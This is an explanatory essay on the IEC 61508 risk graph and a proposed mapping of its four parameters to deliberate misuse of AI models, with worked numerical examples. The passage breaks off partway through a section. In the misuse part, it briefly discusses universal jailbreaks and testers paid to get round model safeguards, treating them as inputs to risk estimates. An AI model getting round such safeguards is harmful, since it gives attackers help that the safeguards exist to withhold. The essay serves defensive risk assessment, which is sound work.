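# Adapting the IEC 61508 risk graph to deliberate misuse of AI models

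## How the IEC 61508 risk graph sets a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep machines and industrial plant from injuring people. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010. A typical example of such a system is a trip that closes a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. An engineer specifying such a trip must decide how reliable it needs to be, and the risk graph is one of several tools for doing so. It is a decision tree in which the user makes four judgements about a hazard, follows the branch for each, and arrives at one of four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

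A company that develops an AI model faces a similar decision about how well its protections must work, given how often people will try to use the model to do harm and how bad the result could be. Whether the risk graph can help depends on what its four judgements measure in the plant, and some of them measure something other than their names suggest.

Part 5 of IEC's seven-part standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, collects example methods, including the risk graph. The risk graph is Annex D in the first edition, whose text is available in a pre-publication copy (1997), and Annex E in the second edition (2010). Both editions label the annex informative, meaning that its use is optional. Edition 2 is still the published one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists Edition 3 for early 2027, and voting on the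 new Part 5 closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry (2026). The entry lists two significant technical changes, updated references and alignment with the other parts, so the method will probably change little.

### From a hazard to a failure probability

IEC calls the machine or plant that creates the danger the equipment under control. This equipment normally has its own control system, which keeps pressure or speed where the operators want it. Together they pose a risk, which is assessed with human error included but without any protective features. Protective systems must reduce that risk to a tolerable level, which IEC's 1997 text bases on what society currently accepts in a given context.

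A demand is an occasion on which a protective system must act to prevent harm: the pressure has passed its limit and the trip has to close the valve. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that the system fails to act when a demand arrives. Now let Fnp be the frequency of the hazardous event with no protection, which is also the demand rate on the trip, and let Ft be the highest tolerable frequency. A trip that fails on a fraction PFD of its demands lets through Fnp × PFD events a year. That product may not exceed Ft, so:

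PFD ≤ Ft / Fnp

Suppose a vessel would burst once in 20 years without its trip, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. Then Fnp is 0.05 a year, Ft is 0.0001 a year, and the trip's PFD can be at most 0.002, or one failure in 500 demands. IEC 61508 groups these requirements into four bands, each ten times stricter than the one below. Torres-Echeverria's *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* lists the bands with their risk reduction factors, which are 1 divided by the PFD.

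| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The vessel needs a SIL 2 trip, but SIL 2 includes trips with a PFD of 0.009, which is 4.5 times the target of 0.002. The band is less precise than the calculated target, so an engineer who has calculated a target should keep that figure.

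These PFD bands apply in what IEC calls low demand mode, with no more than one demand a year. For more frequent or continuous demands, IEC uses the rate of dangerous failure per hour instead. In low demand mode, IEC also doesn't allow anyone to claim a PFD below 0.00001 for a safety function that a single system carries out.

### What the four judgements measure

The division above requires a value for Fnp. IEC suggests using failure rates from comparable situations, databases or calculation, but many teams have none of these for the hazard they are assessing. The risk graph uses a set of rough classes instead of a single number. It starts from R = f × C, where R is the risk and f is the frequency of the hazardous event, both with no safety-related system in place, and C is the consequence of the event. It then splits f into three influences, F, P and W, which together with C make four parameters.

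C is the severity of the outcome. In IEC's machinery example, the classes run from minor injury, through serious permanent injury or one death, to several deaths and then very many. IEC designed these classes for harm to people and notes that environmental or material damage would need a different scheme.

F is how often, and for how long, people are in the hazardous zone. It matters because an explosion in an empty yard, for example, kills nobody. Its two classes are rare to more frequent exposure and frequent to permanent exposure.

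P is the possibility of failing to avoid the hazardous event, once the protection has not worked but people may still escape. IEC lists the factors that affect it: whether skilled people supervise the process, how fast the event develops, how easily anyone recognises the danger, whether there is an escape route, and what experience with similar equipment has shown. IEC's example table misleadingly labels this row "possibility of avoiding", without the "failing", although the higher class means that escape is almost impossible.

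W is the probability of the unwanted occurrence. It estimates how often the event would happen with no safety-related system of any technology in place, but with external risk reduction facilities, such as a fire wall or a drain, still counted. A relief valve is a safety-related system of another technology, so under this definition it does not lower W. The annex is inconsistent, however. In explaining the general scheme, IEC writes that the W scale takes account of other risk reduction measures, such as other-technology safety systems. Baybutt's *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)* follows this looser reading and describes W as the frequency with other safeguards operating. Either reading can work if everyone applies the same one, but a team that uses a relief valve to lower W and then also subtracts it from the final requirement counts it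 twice.

Two other provisions in the 1997 annex are relevant to using the graph in unfamiliar settings. A team with little or no experience of the equipment may calculate W, but IEC then requires a worst case prediction. IEC also allows additional parameters where the four existing ones do not capture some aspect of an application, such as new technology in the equipment under control, so that the necessary risk reduction can be estimated more accurately.

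### The tree itself

Baybutt traces the method to a 1994 German standard, DIN V 19250. In IEC's general scheme, C has four classes, A to D, in rising order of harm. F and P each have two classes, A and B, and W has three, with W3 the most frequent. C, F and P together determine which of six rows applies, and W determines the column. In the table below, "None" means no safety requirement, "a" means no special safety requirement, and "b" means that a single electronic safety system is not enough.

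| Branches taken | W3 | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | a | none | none |
| CB, FA, PA | SIL 1 | a | none |
| CB with one of FB or PB; or CC, FA, PA | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | a |
| CB, FB, PB; or CC with one of FB or PB; or CD, FA, PA | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| CC, FB, PB; or CD with one of FB or PB | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| CD, FB, PB | b | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |

Above the bottom class of C, each step to a worse class of C, F or P moves the user down one row, and each step to a worse class of W moves the user one column to the left. Each move makes the requirement one band stricter, because each class stands for roughly a factor of ten, and so does each SIL. The graph therefore multiplies these factors by adding their exponents, without showing the numbers.

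IEC prints a second graph, from the machinery sector, that has eight outputs instead of six. It leaves out P when several people could die, and both F and P when very many could. Neither graph is the official version, because IEC says each sector has to define the parameters and their weightings for itself.

### Calibration, and where the tolerable risk hides

Calibration assigns numerical ranges to the classes so that the graph's output meets a stated tolerable risk. IEC 61511, the sector standard for chemical plants and refineries, includes an example. The United States adopted this standard with small changes as ANSI/ISA 84.00.01. Torres-Echeverria summarises the ranges as follows.

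| Parameter | Class | Range |
|---|---|---|
| C, expected deaths if the area is occupied | CA | minor injury |
| | CB | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| | CC | above 0.1, up to 1.0 |
| | CD | above 1.0 |
| F, share of time the area is occupied | FA | below 10% |
| | FB | 10% or more |
| P, failing to avoid the event | PA | all three conditions below hold |
| | PB | at least one does not |
| W, demands per year | W1 | below 0.1 D |
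| | W2 | 0.1 D up to D |
| | W3 | D to 10 D |

The value of C is the number of people present multiplied by their vulnerability, which is 0.01 for a small release of flammable or toxic material, 0.1 for a large one, 0.5 if the large release is also likely to ignite or is highly toxic, and 1 for a rupture or explosion. The better class of P applies only if three conditions are met: something alerts the operator that the safety system has failed; there are independent means to shut the process down or let everyone escape; and more than an hour passes between the alert and the event, or the time is definitely sufficient for what people have to do.

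D is the calibration factor, a rate per year that the user sets so that the residual risk is tolerable. The user can set it by following a cautious practice that IEC described in 2010, which places the class boundaries so that a hazard at the worst edge of every class at once still meets the target. For example, the worst edge of the branch CC, FA, PB, W3 has 1.0 expected deaths, 10% occupancy, no chance of escape and a demand rate of 10 D, which multiply to D deaths a year. The graph assigns SIL 3, which reduces this by a factor of at least 1,000, to at most D/1,000. If PA stands for a one in ten chance of not escaping, the other cells also come out at D/1,000, except those in class CD, which has no upper edge. D should therefore be 1,000 times the number of deaths a year that is tolerable from a single hazard.

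*Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511* (Wass, 2004) shows one way to derive that last number from criteria of the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. For a single industrial activity, the regulator treats an event that kills 50 people once every 5,000 years as the edge of the unacceptable, and a frequency a hundred times lower as broadly acceptable. Wass, a consultant, chooses a target between the two, 50 deaths every 50,000 years, and scales it down to one death every 1,000 years for a whole site. (The paper prints 100 years at one point, which contradicts its next step.) He assumes that a typical site has 100 separate hazards that could each kill one person, so each hazard may cause a death once in 100,000 years.

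The count of 100 in the last step is an assumption about the rest of the site, unrelated to the hazard under study. Wass points out that a site with only ten such hazards could accept ten times the risk from each.

### One vessel, followed through

In an invented but ordinary case, a pressure control loop on a vessel fails about once in 20 years, and the vessel then ruptures within ten minutes unless a trip closes the feed. One operator walks through the area for an hour in each twelve-hour shift. Wass's target of one death in 100,000 years makes D equal to 0.01 a year.

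A rupture has a vulnerability of 1 and one person is exposed, so C is 1.0, the top of class CC. Occupancy is about 8%, which gives FA. The operator gets no warning that the trip has failed, and the ten minutes available is less than the required hour, so P falls in class PB. The demand rate of 0.05 a year lies between D and 10 D, which gives W3. For these four parameters, the risk graph requires SIL 3 for the trip.

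A direct calculation gives SIL 2, one level below the graph's result. Without the trip, the vessel would kill an average of 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 people a year. The tolerable figure is 0.00001, so the trip may fail on at most one demand in 400. The graph is too strict here because it assumes every value is at the worst edge of its class. IEC itself describes this as very conservative, since few real hazards are at that edge. Torres-Echeverria estimates that one extra SIL costs tens of thousands of dollars for each safety function.

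If the same vessel, with the same operator and trip, stands on a site with ten lethal hazards instead of 100, D rises to 0.1, the demand rate now falls in W2, and the graph gives SIL 2.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the main alternative to the risk graph, calculates the required risk reduction from the same facts. It multiplies the frequency of an initiating cause by the failure probability of each independent protection layer, then by modifiers such as occupancy. It compares the result with the tolerable frequency, and the trip must provide any further reduction needed. A layer counts only if it can prevent the consequence, works independently of the cause and of the other layers, and can be audited. Suppose the vessel also has a relief valve that fails one time in 100. LOPA then gives 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.00004 deaths a year, and the trip has to reduce this by a factor of four,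 which is less than SIL 1 requires. On the risk graph, crediting the valve in W puts the hazard in W1 and gives SIL 1, again one band higher than LOPA.

### Where the method is weak

Clive De Salis wrote a guide to designing and calibrating risk graphs, *Using Risk Graphs for Safety Integrity Level (SIL) Assessment* (2011). His first complaint, as Torres-Echeverria reports it, is about how people use the published graphs. Those in the IEC standards are examples that are not tied to any particular plant or tolerable risk, so a company that copies one adopts someone else's unstated target. Companies do seem to do this. Pearce, Catmur and Stevens (2004), in *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508*, report instances suggesting that firms do not always understand the importance of risk criteria in applying the standard. Even in a calibrated graph, the criterion is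 built into the class boundaries, where a reader of the result cannot see it, whereas LOPA lists the target in its own column. Torres-Echeverria concludes that risk graphs are unsuitable for demonstrating that residual risk has reached a specific tolerable value.

W is the hardest judgement to make. Wass found that, without an experienced risk assessor, teams could not make realistic estimates for anything rarer than about once in 3 to 33 years. They also tended to be optimistic. Design teams would name many features that seemed to prevent the hazard, but on inspection some of these were not independent of each other. Baybutt adds that W combines two factors that each vary by orders of magnitude, the frequency of the initiating cause and the chance that existing safeguards fail. F and P each get their own branch, although they typically vary only between 0.1 and 1. His revised graph gives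 initiating causes six levels, from once a year to once in 100,000 years, and gives safeguards three levels of their own. He also objects that the standard calls W a probability when it is a frequency.

F and P each have only two classes, so a team must choose between extremes. In the vessel example above, if an operator spends 75 minutes of each shift in the area instead of 60, occupancy rises from 8% to just over 10%. That moves F to FB and raises the requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 4, which is ten times stricter. Baybutt expects teams to disagree more when there is no intermediate class. He also warns that the five considerations under P overlap with other parameters, so a team can take credit for one feature twice.

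The most serious gap in the risk graph, at least for a plant that follows it faithfully, is common cause failure, in which a single cause disables several things at once. Suppose the control loop and the trip on the vessel read the same pressure sensor, and one control failure in ten happens because the sensor reads low. Those failures create a demand on the trip and also stop it from detecting the high pressure. They lead to 0.005 ruptures a year, more than 100 times as many as a SIL 3 trip lets through from all other causes, which is at most 0.000045. The risk graph has no branch for the shared sensor. The general annex of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does illustrate failures shared between a control system and a safety system, but a team that reads only the graph will not see them. LOPA has the same gap, as both De Salis and Torres-Echeverria acknowledge.

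De Salis observes that LOPA's input numbers are hard to find and may rest on educated guesses, and that they can give an illusion of accuracy when the answer is good only to an order of magnitude. This weakness matters for any attempt to quantify an unfamiliar danger. Baybutt nevertheless favored the more quantitative methods in a later article, *The use of risk matrices and risk graphs for SIL determination* (2013), partly because risk graphs handle the allocation of risk criteria and the total risk of a facility poorly.

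### Random and systematic failure

A PFD describes how often a system fails, and IEC 61508 treats two kinds of failure very differently. Random hardware failures come from components that wear out or break. Engineers can estimate their rate with reasonable accuracy, combine the rates of several parts using ordinary probability, and make the system more reliable by installing a spare channel.

Systematic failures come from the design. For example, a programmer might store the pressure reading in a field too small for values above a certain limit. Each time the pressure passes that limit, the trip misreads it and stays open, and a second trip running the same program fails in the same way. Such a failure occurs whenever its triggering conditions arise, and only then, so an average over demands describes it badly unless someone knows how often that happens. IEC noted in 1997 that redundant channels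 of identical hardware work very well against random failure but do little against systematic failure.

In 2010 IEC stated that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures. It still lets a manufacturer claim the target failure figure for a safety function if the system meets all the requirements of the standard, including those for avoiding and controlling design faults. Those requirements draw on industry experience and judgement. For a trip that depends heavily on software, "SIL 3" is therefore partly a measured failure rate and partly a certificate that the developers followed practices which experience associates with good results, so the certificate's value depends on the quality of that experience.

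### Terms for deliberate misuse

Analysing deliberate harm instead of accidents requires some terms that plant engineers don't need. A threat actor is a person or group that intends to cause the harm and would act on that intention. An attempt is one effort by a threat actor to carry out an attack from start to finish, and it may involve many requests to an AI model. Baseline risk is the risk from threat actors who do not use the model in question. Uplift is the increase over that baseline due to AI. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attempts, and efficacy uplift is an increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds. A bottleneck is a step in an attack that stops many attempts and that the attacker cannot skip on the chosen route. Obtaining a controlled material might be one. A safeguard is a measure by the model's developer that blocks, detects or limits misuse. Baybutt uses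 the word more broadly for any protection on a plant, including a gas alarm with an operator to respond to it.

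## What each parameter becomes when the danger is deliberate misuse

Researchers who model AI misuse estimate risk as a product, much as the risk graph does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of threat actors, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure but merges actors and attempts into one annual figure.

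Nobody appears to have published a risk graph whose four parameters describe AI misuse, so the translation below is a proposal. It combines IEC's definitions with parts of these risk models, and several of its choices could reasonably have been different.

### W: attempts per year

W becomes the number of attempts per year with no safeguard on the AI model. It is the number of threat actors multiplied by the attempts each makes per year. Murray and colleagues keep these two numbers separate because AI can change them for different reasons. A model that makes an attack look feasible may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and one that speeds up the work lets the same people try more often. Both effects are volume uplift and raise W.

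IEC 61508 lets external measures such as a fire wall count towards a lower W. For misuse, the equivalent measures are those that already discourage people from making an attempt, such as the prospect of arrest. Obstacles that stop people after they have started belong in P. The developer's own safeguards belong in neither parameter, because the graph is meant to determine how reliable they must be.

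Attempts are a better unit for W than harmful requests. A safeguard has to act on each request, but requests don't turn into harm at a steady rate. One attempt may involve many requests, and curious people send many with no attack in mind. If W counts attempts, the PFD must also be per attempt, which is the chance that the safeguard fails to deny the attacker the model's help over the whole attempt.

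The risk graph also needs a definition of an attempt, and it must be the same for W and P. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, though other definitions are possible. If there are 0.2 serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.002 a year. Twenty half-hearted attempts a year with a 0.01% chance each give the same number. The risk graph can still treat the two cases very differently, because W is a hundred times larger in the second, while P is already in its lower class in the first and can't drop further to compensate.

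Multiplying actors by attempts could also stop working as a way to estimate W. Anterola and colleagues point out that if AI systems carry out attacks autonomously at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. The number of threat actors would then no longer limit W.

### P: the bottlenecks that remain

In a plant, P applies after the protection has failed, when people may still be able to escape. The corresponding moment in misuse comes after the safeguard has failed and the model has helped the attacker, who still has to complete the rest of the attack. P becomes the attempt's chance of success, meaning the chance that the remaining bottlenecks fail to stop it. Efficacy uplift raises P.

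Anterola and colleagues calculate this chance by multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage of the attack, where each probability assumes success at the earlier stages. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attack has five stages and an unaided attacker has a 40% chance at each. The chance of passing all five is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. If AI raises the chance at two stages to 90%, the total rises to about 5%. Even if AI made success at those two stages certain, the total would be only 6.4%, because the chance at each of the other three would still be 40%.

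That calculation underestimates the attacker's chance of success when a stage can be passed by more than one route. Anterola and colleagues therefore count such a stage as passed if any route works. If one of the three remaining stages in the example has two independent routes, each with a 40% chance of working, the chance of passing that stage is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from about 5% to about 8%.

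Clymer and colleagues estimate the same quantity, P, from the time attackers spend. They take a curve showing how an attempt's chance of success grows with the days spent on it, and average it over a distribution of how many days threat actors are willing to spend. They model safeguards as a delay. An attacker who can make Q requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time needed to get around the safeguards. They estimate E(r) by paying testers to break the safeguards. Someone who would give up after a month gets less far in that month, so fewer attempts succeed. The calculation assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.

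A more literal translation of P would ask whether victims can avoid harm once an attack is under way, for example by evacuating or getting treatment in time. The bottlenecks would then have to move into W, which would count attacks that would succeed. This fits the phrase "unwanted occurrence" quite well, but it combines the frequency of attempts with the failure of obstacles, which is close to what Baybutt objects to in the plant version of W. It also puts volume uplift and efficacy uplift into the same number. It seems better to let evacuation and treatment reduce C, since they lower the harm from an attack that has succeeded.

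The plant's conditions for the better class of P, such as enough time to act after the safety system fails, also have a parallel in misuse. Clymer and colleagues simulate a case in which a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer any question as if it had no safeguards, suddenly appears. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, and their hypothetical developer has committed to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month. This leaves a margin for avoiding harm, but the margin comes from the developer's response to a broken safeguard. A team that credits it in both P and the safeguard's reliability counts it twice.

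### F: exposed victims or actors with access

F, which represents occupancy in a plant, has two plausible counterparts. One is the share of potential victims that an attack could reach, such as the fraction of computers still running a vulnerable program. The other is the share of threat actors who have access to the AI model. A developer influences this second share by choosing how to release the model, for example as open weights that anyone can download and run, or as a service open only to approved customers.

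Defining F as the share of victims keeps its original meaning. In the plant, F describes the people who would be hurt. It doesn't affect how often the pressure rises, and the trip doesn't change it. Access describes the threat actor, who is the source of the danger. A threat actor without access places no demand on the safeguard, so access affects the demand rate and belongs with W.

Putting access in F also causes errors. Access affects only the risk that comes through the model, so multiplying the whole product by it would also shrink the baseline risk from attackers who don't use the model. Restricting access is also a safeguard, and Clymer and colleagues include know-your-customer checks, which verify who is opening an account, among the developer's safeguards. If a team lowers F because of these checks and then credits them again when it judges whether the safeguards meet the required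 SIL, it counts them twice, like a plant engineer who counts a relief valve in W and again in the final requirement.

The nearest published counterpart to an access-based F is the exposure scalar that Anterola and colleagues use to multiply AI-enabled harm according to how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 for a public API, through which anyone can send requests to the developer's servers, and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safety layers. Because the scalar can exceed 1, it is not a share and doesn't fit the role of F. For restricted access, its value depends on how often identity checks accept the wrong person, jailbreaks work and attackers take over someone else's account. These are failure rates of safeguards, so the scalar is closer to a PFD than to an occupancy.

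Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model with the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They calculate that staying below a benchmark of $1 billion would require reducing effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Read as a PFD, 0.015 falls in SIL 1. With a benchmark of $500 million, the figure is 0.74%, which falls in SIL 2. The inputs are their own rough assumptions, and they ask readers to treat the percentages as illustrative.

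If F is the share of victims exposed, most misuse hazards would be in the higher class, because an attacker can choose a time and place where people are present. F still matters where something outside the attacker's control limits exposure, such as existing immunity to a disease in part of the population. IEC 61508 allows extra parameters, so a team that wants to show access separately can include one for it, as long as that parameter multiplies only the added risk.

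### C: harm per successful attack

C, the consequence parameter, becomes the expected harm from one successful attack. Its meaning changes less than that of any other parameter, but its scale has to change the most. The calibrated example for chemical plants puts everything above one expected death in its top class, so an attack that kills two people would be in the same class as one that kills 100,000.

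The units also differ between types of attack. Anterola and colleagues count dollars for cyberattacks and casualties for biological ones. They link both to SB-53, a California law on advanced AI, which sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The classes for C could use the same pairing, with one class starting at 50 deaths for biological attacks and at $1 billion for cyberattacks.

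Murray and colleagues warn that their method, which captures uncertainty about the mean, probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm. They recommend modelling the extremes separately. On a risk graph, that means assessing attacks that might kill ten people separately from attacks that might kill 100,000.

AI can also raise C by letting attackers go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. The companion cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), calls this target uplift. The study quantified nine attack scenarios with estimates from experts and from language models playing experts. Across those scenarios, all four factors in the product contributed to the increase in risk, and none was consistently the main one.

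| Parameter | In the plant | In misuse | How AI can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | demands on the trip per year | threat actors × attempts per actor per year | volume uplift |
| F | share of time the area is occupied | share of potential victims an attack could reach | wider reach, where F is not already near 1 |
| P | chance of failing to escape | chance that the remaining bottlenecks fail to stop an attempt | efficacy uplift |
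| C | deaths if people are present | harm per successful attack | larger or better defended targets |

The graph treats its parameters as independent, which is questionable when AI provides uplift, because more people may attempt attacks if AI makes them more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits this link between the number of actors and the chance of success. A team that raises P because of AI should therefore consider whether it must also raise W.

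### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The example concerns one kind of attack that would kill 1,000 people on average if it succeeded.

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors | 5 | 10 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Attempts per year (W) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (P) | 1% | 5% |
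| Deaths per success (C) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 20 |

Each threat actor makes one attempt every 25 years on average. A successful attack happens about once in 500 years without the model and about once in 50 years with it. The model adds 18 expected deaths a year. Suppose society would tolerate 0.06 added deaths a year from this hazard, an arbitrary figure chosen for the arithmetic. The safeguard must then reduce the added harm by a factor of 18 / 0.06 = 300. Its PFD can be at most 1/300, or about 0.0033, which falls in SIL 2.

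If there are ten times as many threat actors in both columns (50 and 100), the expected deaths become 20 and 200. The model then adds 180 deaths, and the safeguard must reduce this by a factor of 3,000, which is SIL 3. The AI model and the tolerable risk are the same as before. The required reliability of a safeguard therefore depends on how many people want to cause harm, which cannot be measured by testing the model. Published estimates of such numbers exist, but they rest heavily on expert judgement.

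The larger case, with four attempts a year, also falls outside low demand mode, so its requirement under IEC 61508 would strictly be a failure rate per hour.

### What a safeguard can and cannot remove

The calculation divides 18 by 0.06, rather than the total of 20 deaths a year with the AI model, because two of those deaths would happen anyway. In the plant, the trip acts whenever the pressure gets too high, so a perfect trip would remove the whole risk. A safeguard on an AI model acts only when an attacker uses that model, so even a perfect one would not prevent those two deaths. Clymer and colleagues account for this by defining uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

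Leaving out the subtraction gives a plausible but misleading answer. Dividing the total of 20 by 0.06 gives a factor of 333, which is also SIL 2. A team could install a safeguard that meets this requirement and conclude that the total risk is now 0.06 deaths a year, when it would be about 2.05, or 34 times the target. No SIL could bring the total below 0.06, because the baseline alone exceeds it.

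When uplift is small, using the total risk instead of the added risk leads to an unnecessary safeguard. If the model had raised the risk only from 2 to 2.05, the added 0.05 would be below the tolerable 0.06, and the model would need no safeguard for this hazard. Dividing the total by 0.06 would still give about 34, which corresponds to SIL 1.

Reducing the baseline requires measures outside the model. Clymer and colleagues note that greater societal resilience, such as better protection for critical infrastructure, can lower the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does, whether or not the attacker uses AI. If such measures halved the deaths per success in the example, the baseline would fall from 2 to 1 and the added risk from 18 to 9. The safeguard would then need a risk reduction factor of only 150.

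The choice of baseline can change the SIL. Murray and colleagues compare against a world with little or no use of AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, compares against the tools available in 2021. The baseline here also includes people using a competitor's model. Suppose a rival model already gives nine actors a 4% chance of success each time they try. The baseline is then 14.4 deaths a year, the new model adds 5.6, and the required risk reduction falls to a factor of 93, or SIL 1. If every developer makes this comparison, each one's added risk may look modest while the total risk rises.

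A further complication lies in the 18 deaths themselves. They have three sources:

- 8 come from the original five actors, who now succeed more often.
- 2 come from the five new actors, at the old 1% chance of success.
- 8 come from the higher chance of success for those five new actors.

A safeguard that blocks the model's help removes the two groups of 8. It removes the other 2 only if the new actors give up when the model won't help. If they carry on without it, they still cause 2 added deaths a year, which is 33 times the tolerable amount, and making the safeguard more reliable doesn't change that. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a fixed number of attempts per year. A team that includes volume uplift has to estimate how many of the new actors would persist.

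### Why the standard classes are too coarse

The C classes have to be raised to fit the example on the risk graph. Multiplying their boundaries by 1,000 puts an attack that kills 1,000 people at the top edge of CC, where one death was before. The calibration factor D then equals the tolerable number of deaths per year, 0.06, which rounds to 0.1, so W3 covers 0.1 to 1 attempts a year. The calibrated example gives no numerical boundary for P, so PA here means a chance of success below 10%. F is FB because the attacker picks a time when the victims are present.

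Without the AI model, W is 0.2 and P is 1%. With it, W is 0.4 and P is 5%. Both cases fall in W3 and PA, and the graph gives SIL 3 for both. The risk has risen tenfold and the output has not changed. The graph even requires SIL 3 in the baseline case, for a safeguard on a model that nobody uses. (The case with ten times as many actors doesn't fit on the graph at all, because 2 and 4 attempts a year are above 10 D. Torres-Echeverria's summary says only that such rates need higher integrity.)

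The cause is the width of the classes. AI doubled W and multiplied P by five, but neither change was large enough to move the parameter into a new class. Each W class spans a factor of ten, so if a hazard is equally likely to be anywhere within its class on a logarithmic scale, doubling W moves it into the next class only 30% of the time. P is less sensitive because it has only one boundary, at 10%. A fivefold increase changes the class only if the baseline chance is between 2% and 10%, so the graph cannot show that uplift in an attack that starts with a 0.1% chance of success.

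Adding more tenfold classes at the lower end of P would help with very unlikely attacks, but not in the example, because 1% and 5% would both be in the class from 1% to 10%. Even if both scales had as many tenfold classes as necessary, a tenfold rise in risk from a factor of two on one scale and a factor of five on the other would leave the SIL unchanged about 21% of the time and change it by two bands instead of one another 21% of the time.

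Classes half as wide on a logarithmic scale would work better. Their boundaries would be at 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% for P, and at 0.1, 0.3 and 1 attempt a year for W, with each step worth half a SIL. In the example, P moves from the 1% to 3% class into the 3% to 10% class, and W from the 0.1 to 0.3 class into the 0.3 to 1 class, which together add one SIL. The worst edge of each class gives 1,000 × 3% × 0.3 = 9 deaths a year without the model and 1,000 × 10% × 1 = 100 with it. Reducing these to 0.06 requires factors of 150 and about 1,700, so the output goes from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Both are one band stricter than an exact calculation on the same totals, as usually happens when the worst edge is assumed.

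However, finer classes need better estimates, because a team must now place P and W within a factor of about three instead of ten. This can be difficult. In an illustrative calculation for a moderately skilled group of cyber attackers, Anterola and colleagues vary the chances of success at only two stages of the attack. The overall chance of success ranges from about 5% to 12%, which is enough to cross the 10% boundary. They describe their central estimate, 8.4%, as a placeholder.

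Another option is to keep P and W for the baseline and add a fifth parameter for uplift. IEC's provision for extra parameters would allow this. The parameter would be the ratio of the risk with AI to the baseline risk, minus one. In the example that is 10 − 1 = 9, and multiplying by the baseline of 2 gives the 18 added deaths. Classes from 0.1 to 1 and from 1 to 10 would each be worth one SIL, and the graph would include the subtraction it otherwise lacks. However, each additional parameter adds another worst-edge margin. With the standard classes for the baseline, the five-parameter graph gives SIL 4 for the example, which is two bands above the direct calculation. With the half-width classes it gives SIL 3.

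## The case for estimating actors, attempts and success rates

The half-width classes in the last example help only a team that can estimate W and P to within a factor of about three. Some researchers think such estimates are already worth making and have published their own. Most of this work comes from two non-profits, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). SaferAI's researchers led both papers by Murray and colleagues, and GovAI has published estimates for bioterrorism and computer worms.

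### Why put a number on it

AI companies' safety policies mostly follow an if-then pattern, in which a company adds specified safeguards if tests find a specified dangerous capability in a model. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not the risk itself. A company with such a policy can't say how much its safeguards lower the risk, or whether that is enough. The equivalent in a plant would be choosing a SIL without asking how often the pressure rises.

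Proponents also value numerical estimates because they can turn out wrong. If a modeller predicts that AI will increase ransomware damage tenfold next year and the yearly totals barely move, the modeller has to find the factor that was off. A prediction that AI will "significantly increase" the damage is compatible with almost any outcome. Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. Two experts who both call a risk high may never notice that their estimates of the number of attackers differ by a factor of 100.

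Another reason to estimate attempts is that the risk graph already requires it. Class W2 means between 0.1 D and D attempts a year, so a team that selects W2 has implicitly estimated the number of attempts to within a factor of ten. In the invented example above, ten times as many threat actors raised the requirement by one SIL. Anyone who uses the graph has to choose between cases like these, and the modellers want the reasoning behind the choice written down.

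### From a scenario to a distribution of harm

The method has six steps, and the cyber study follows all of them.

A scenario is a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists of each give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues drop the implausible ones and keep those that have historical precedent and where AI seems likely to help the attacker. They admit that this favours attacks that already happen, but argue that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

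The modellers split the scenario into factors. They calculate the frequency of attacks as the number of actors multiplied by attempts per actor, and they break the attack itself into a chain of steps. If the split is too coarse, an expert has to consider many things in one estimate. If it is too fine, the experts each imagine a different route through the attack, and the combined estimates may correspond to an attack that nobody could carry out. The modellers leave out steps that are useful to an attacker but not necessary. They also leave out steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier one, to avoid counting one obstacle twice.

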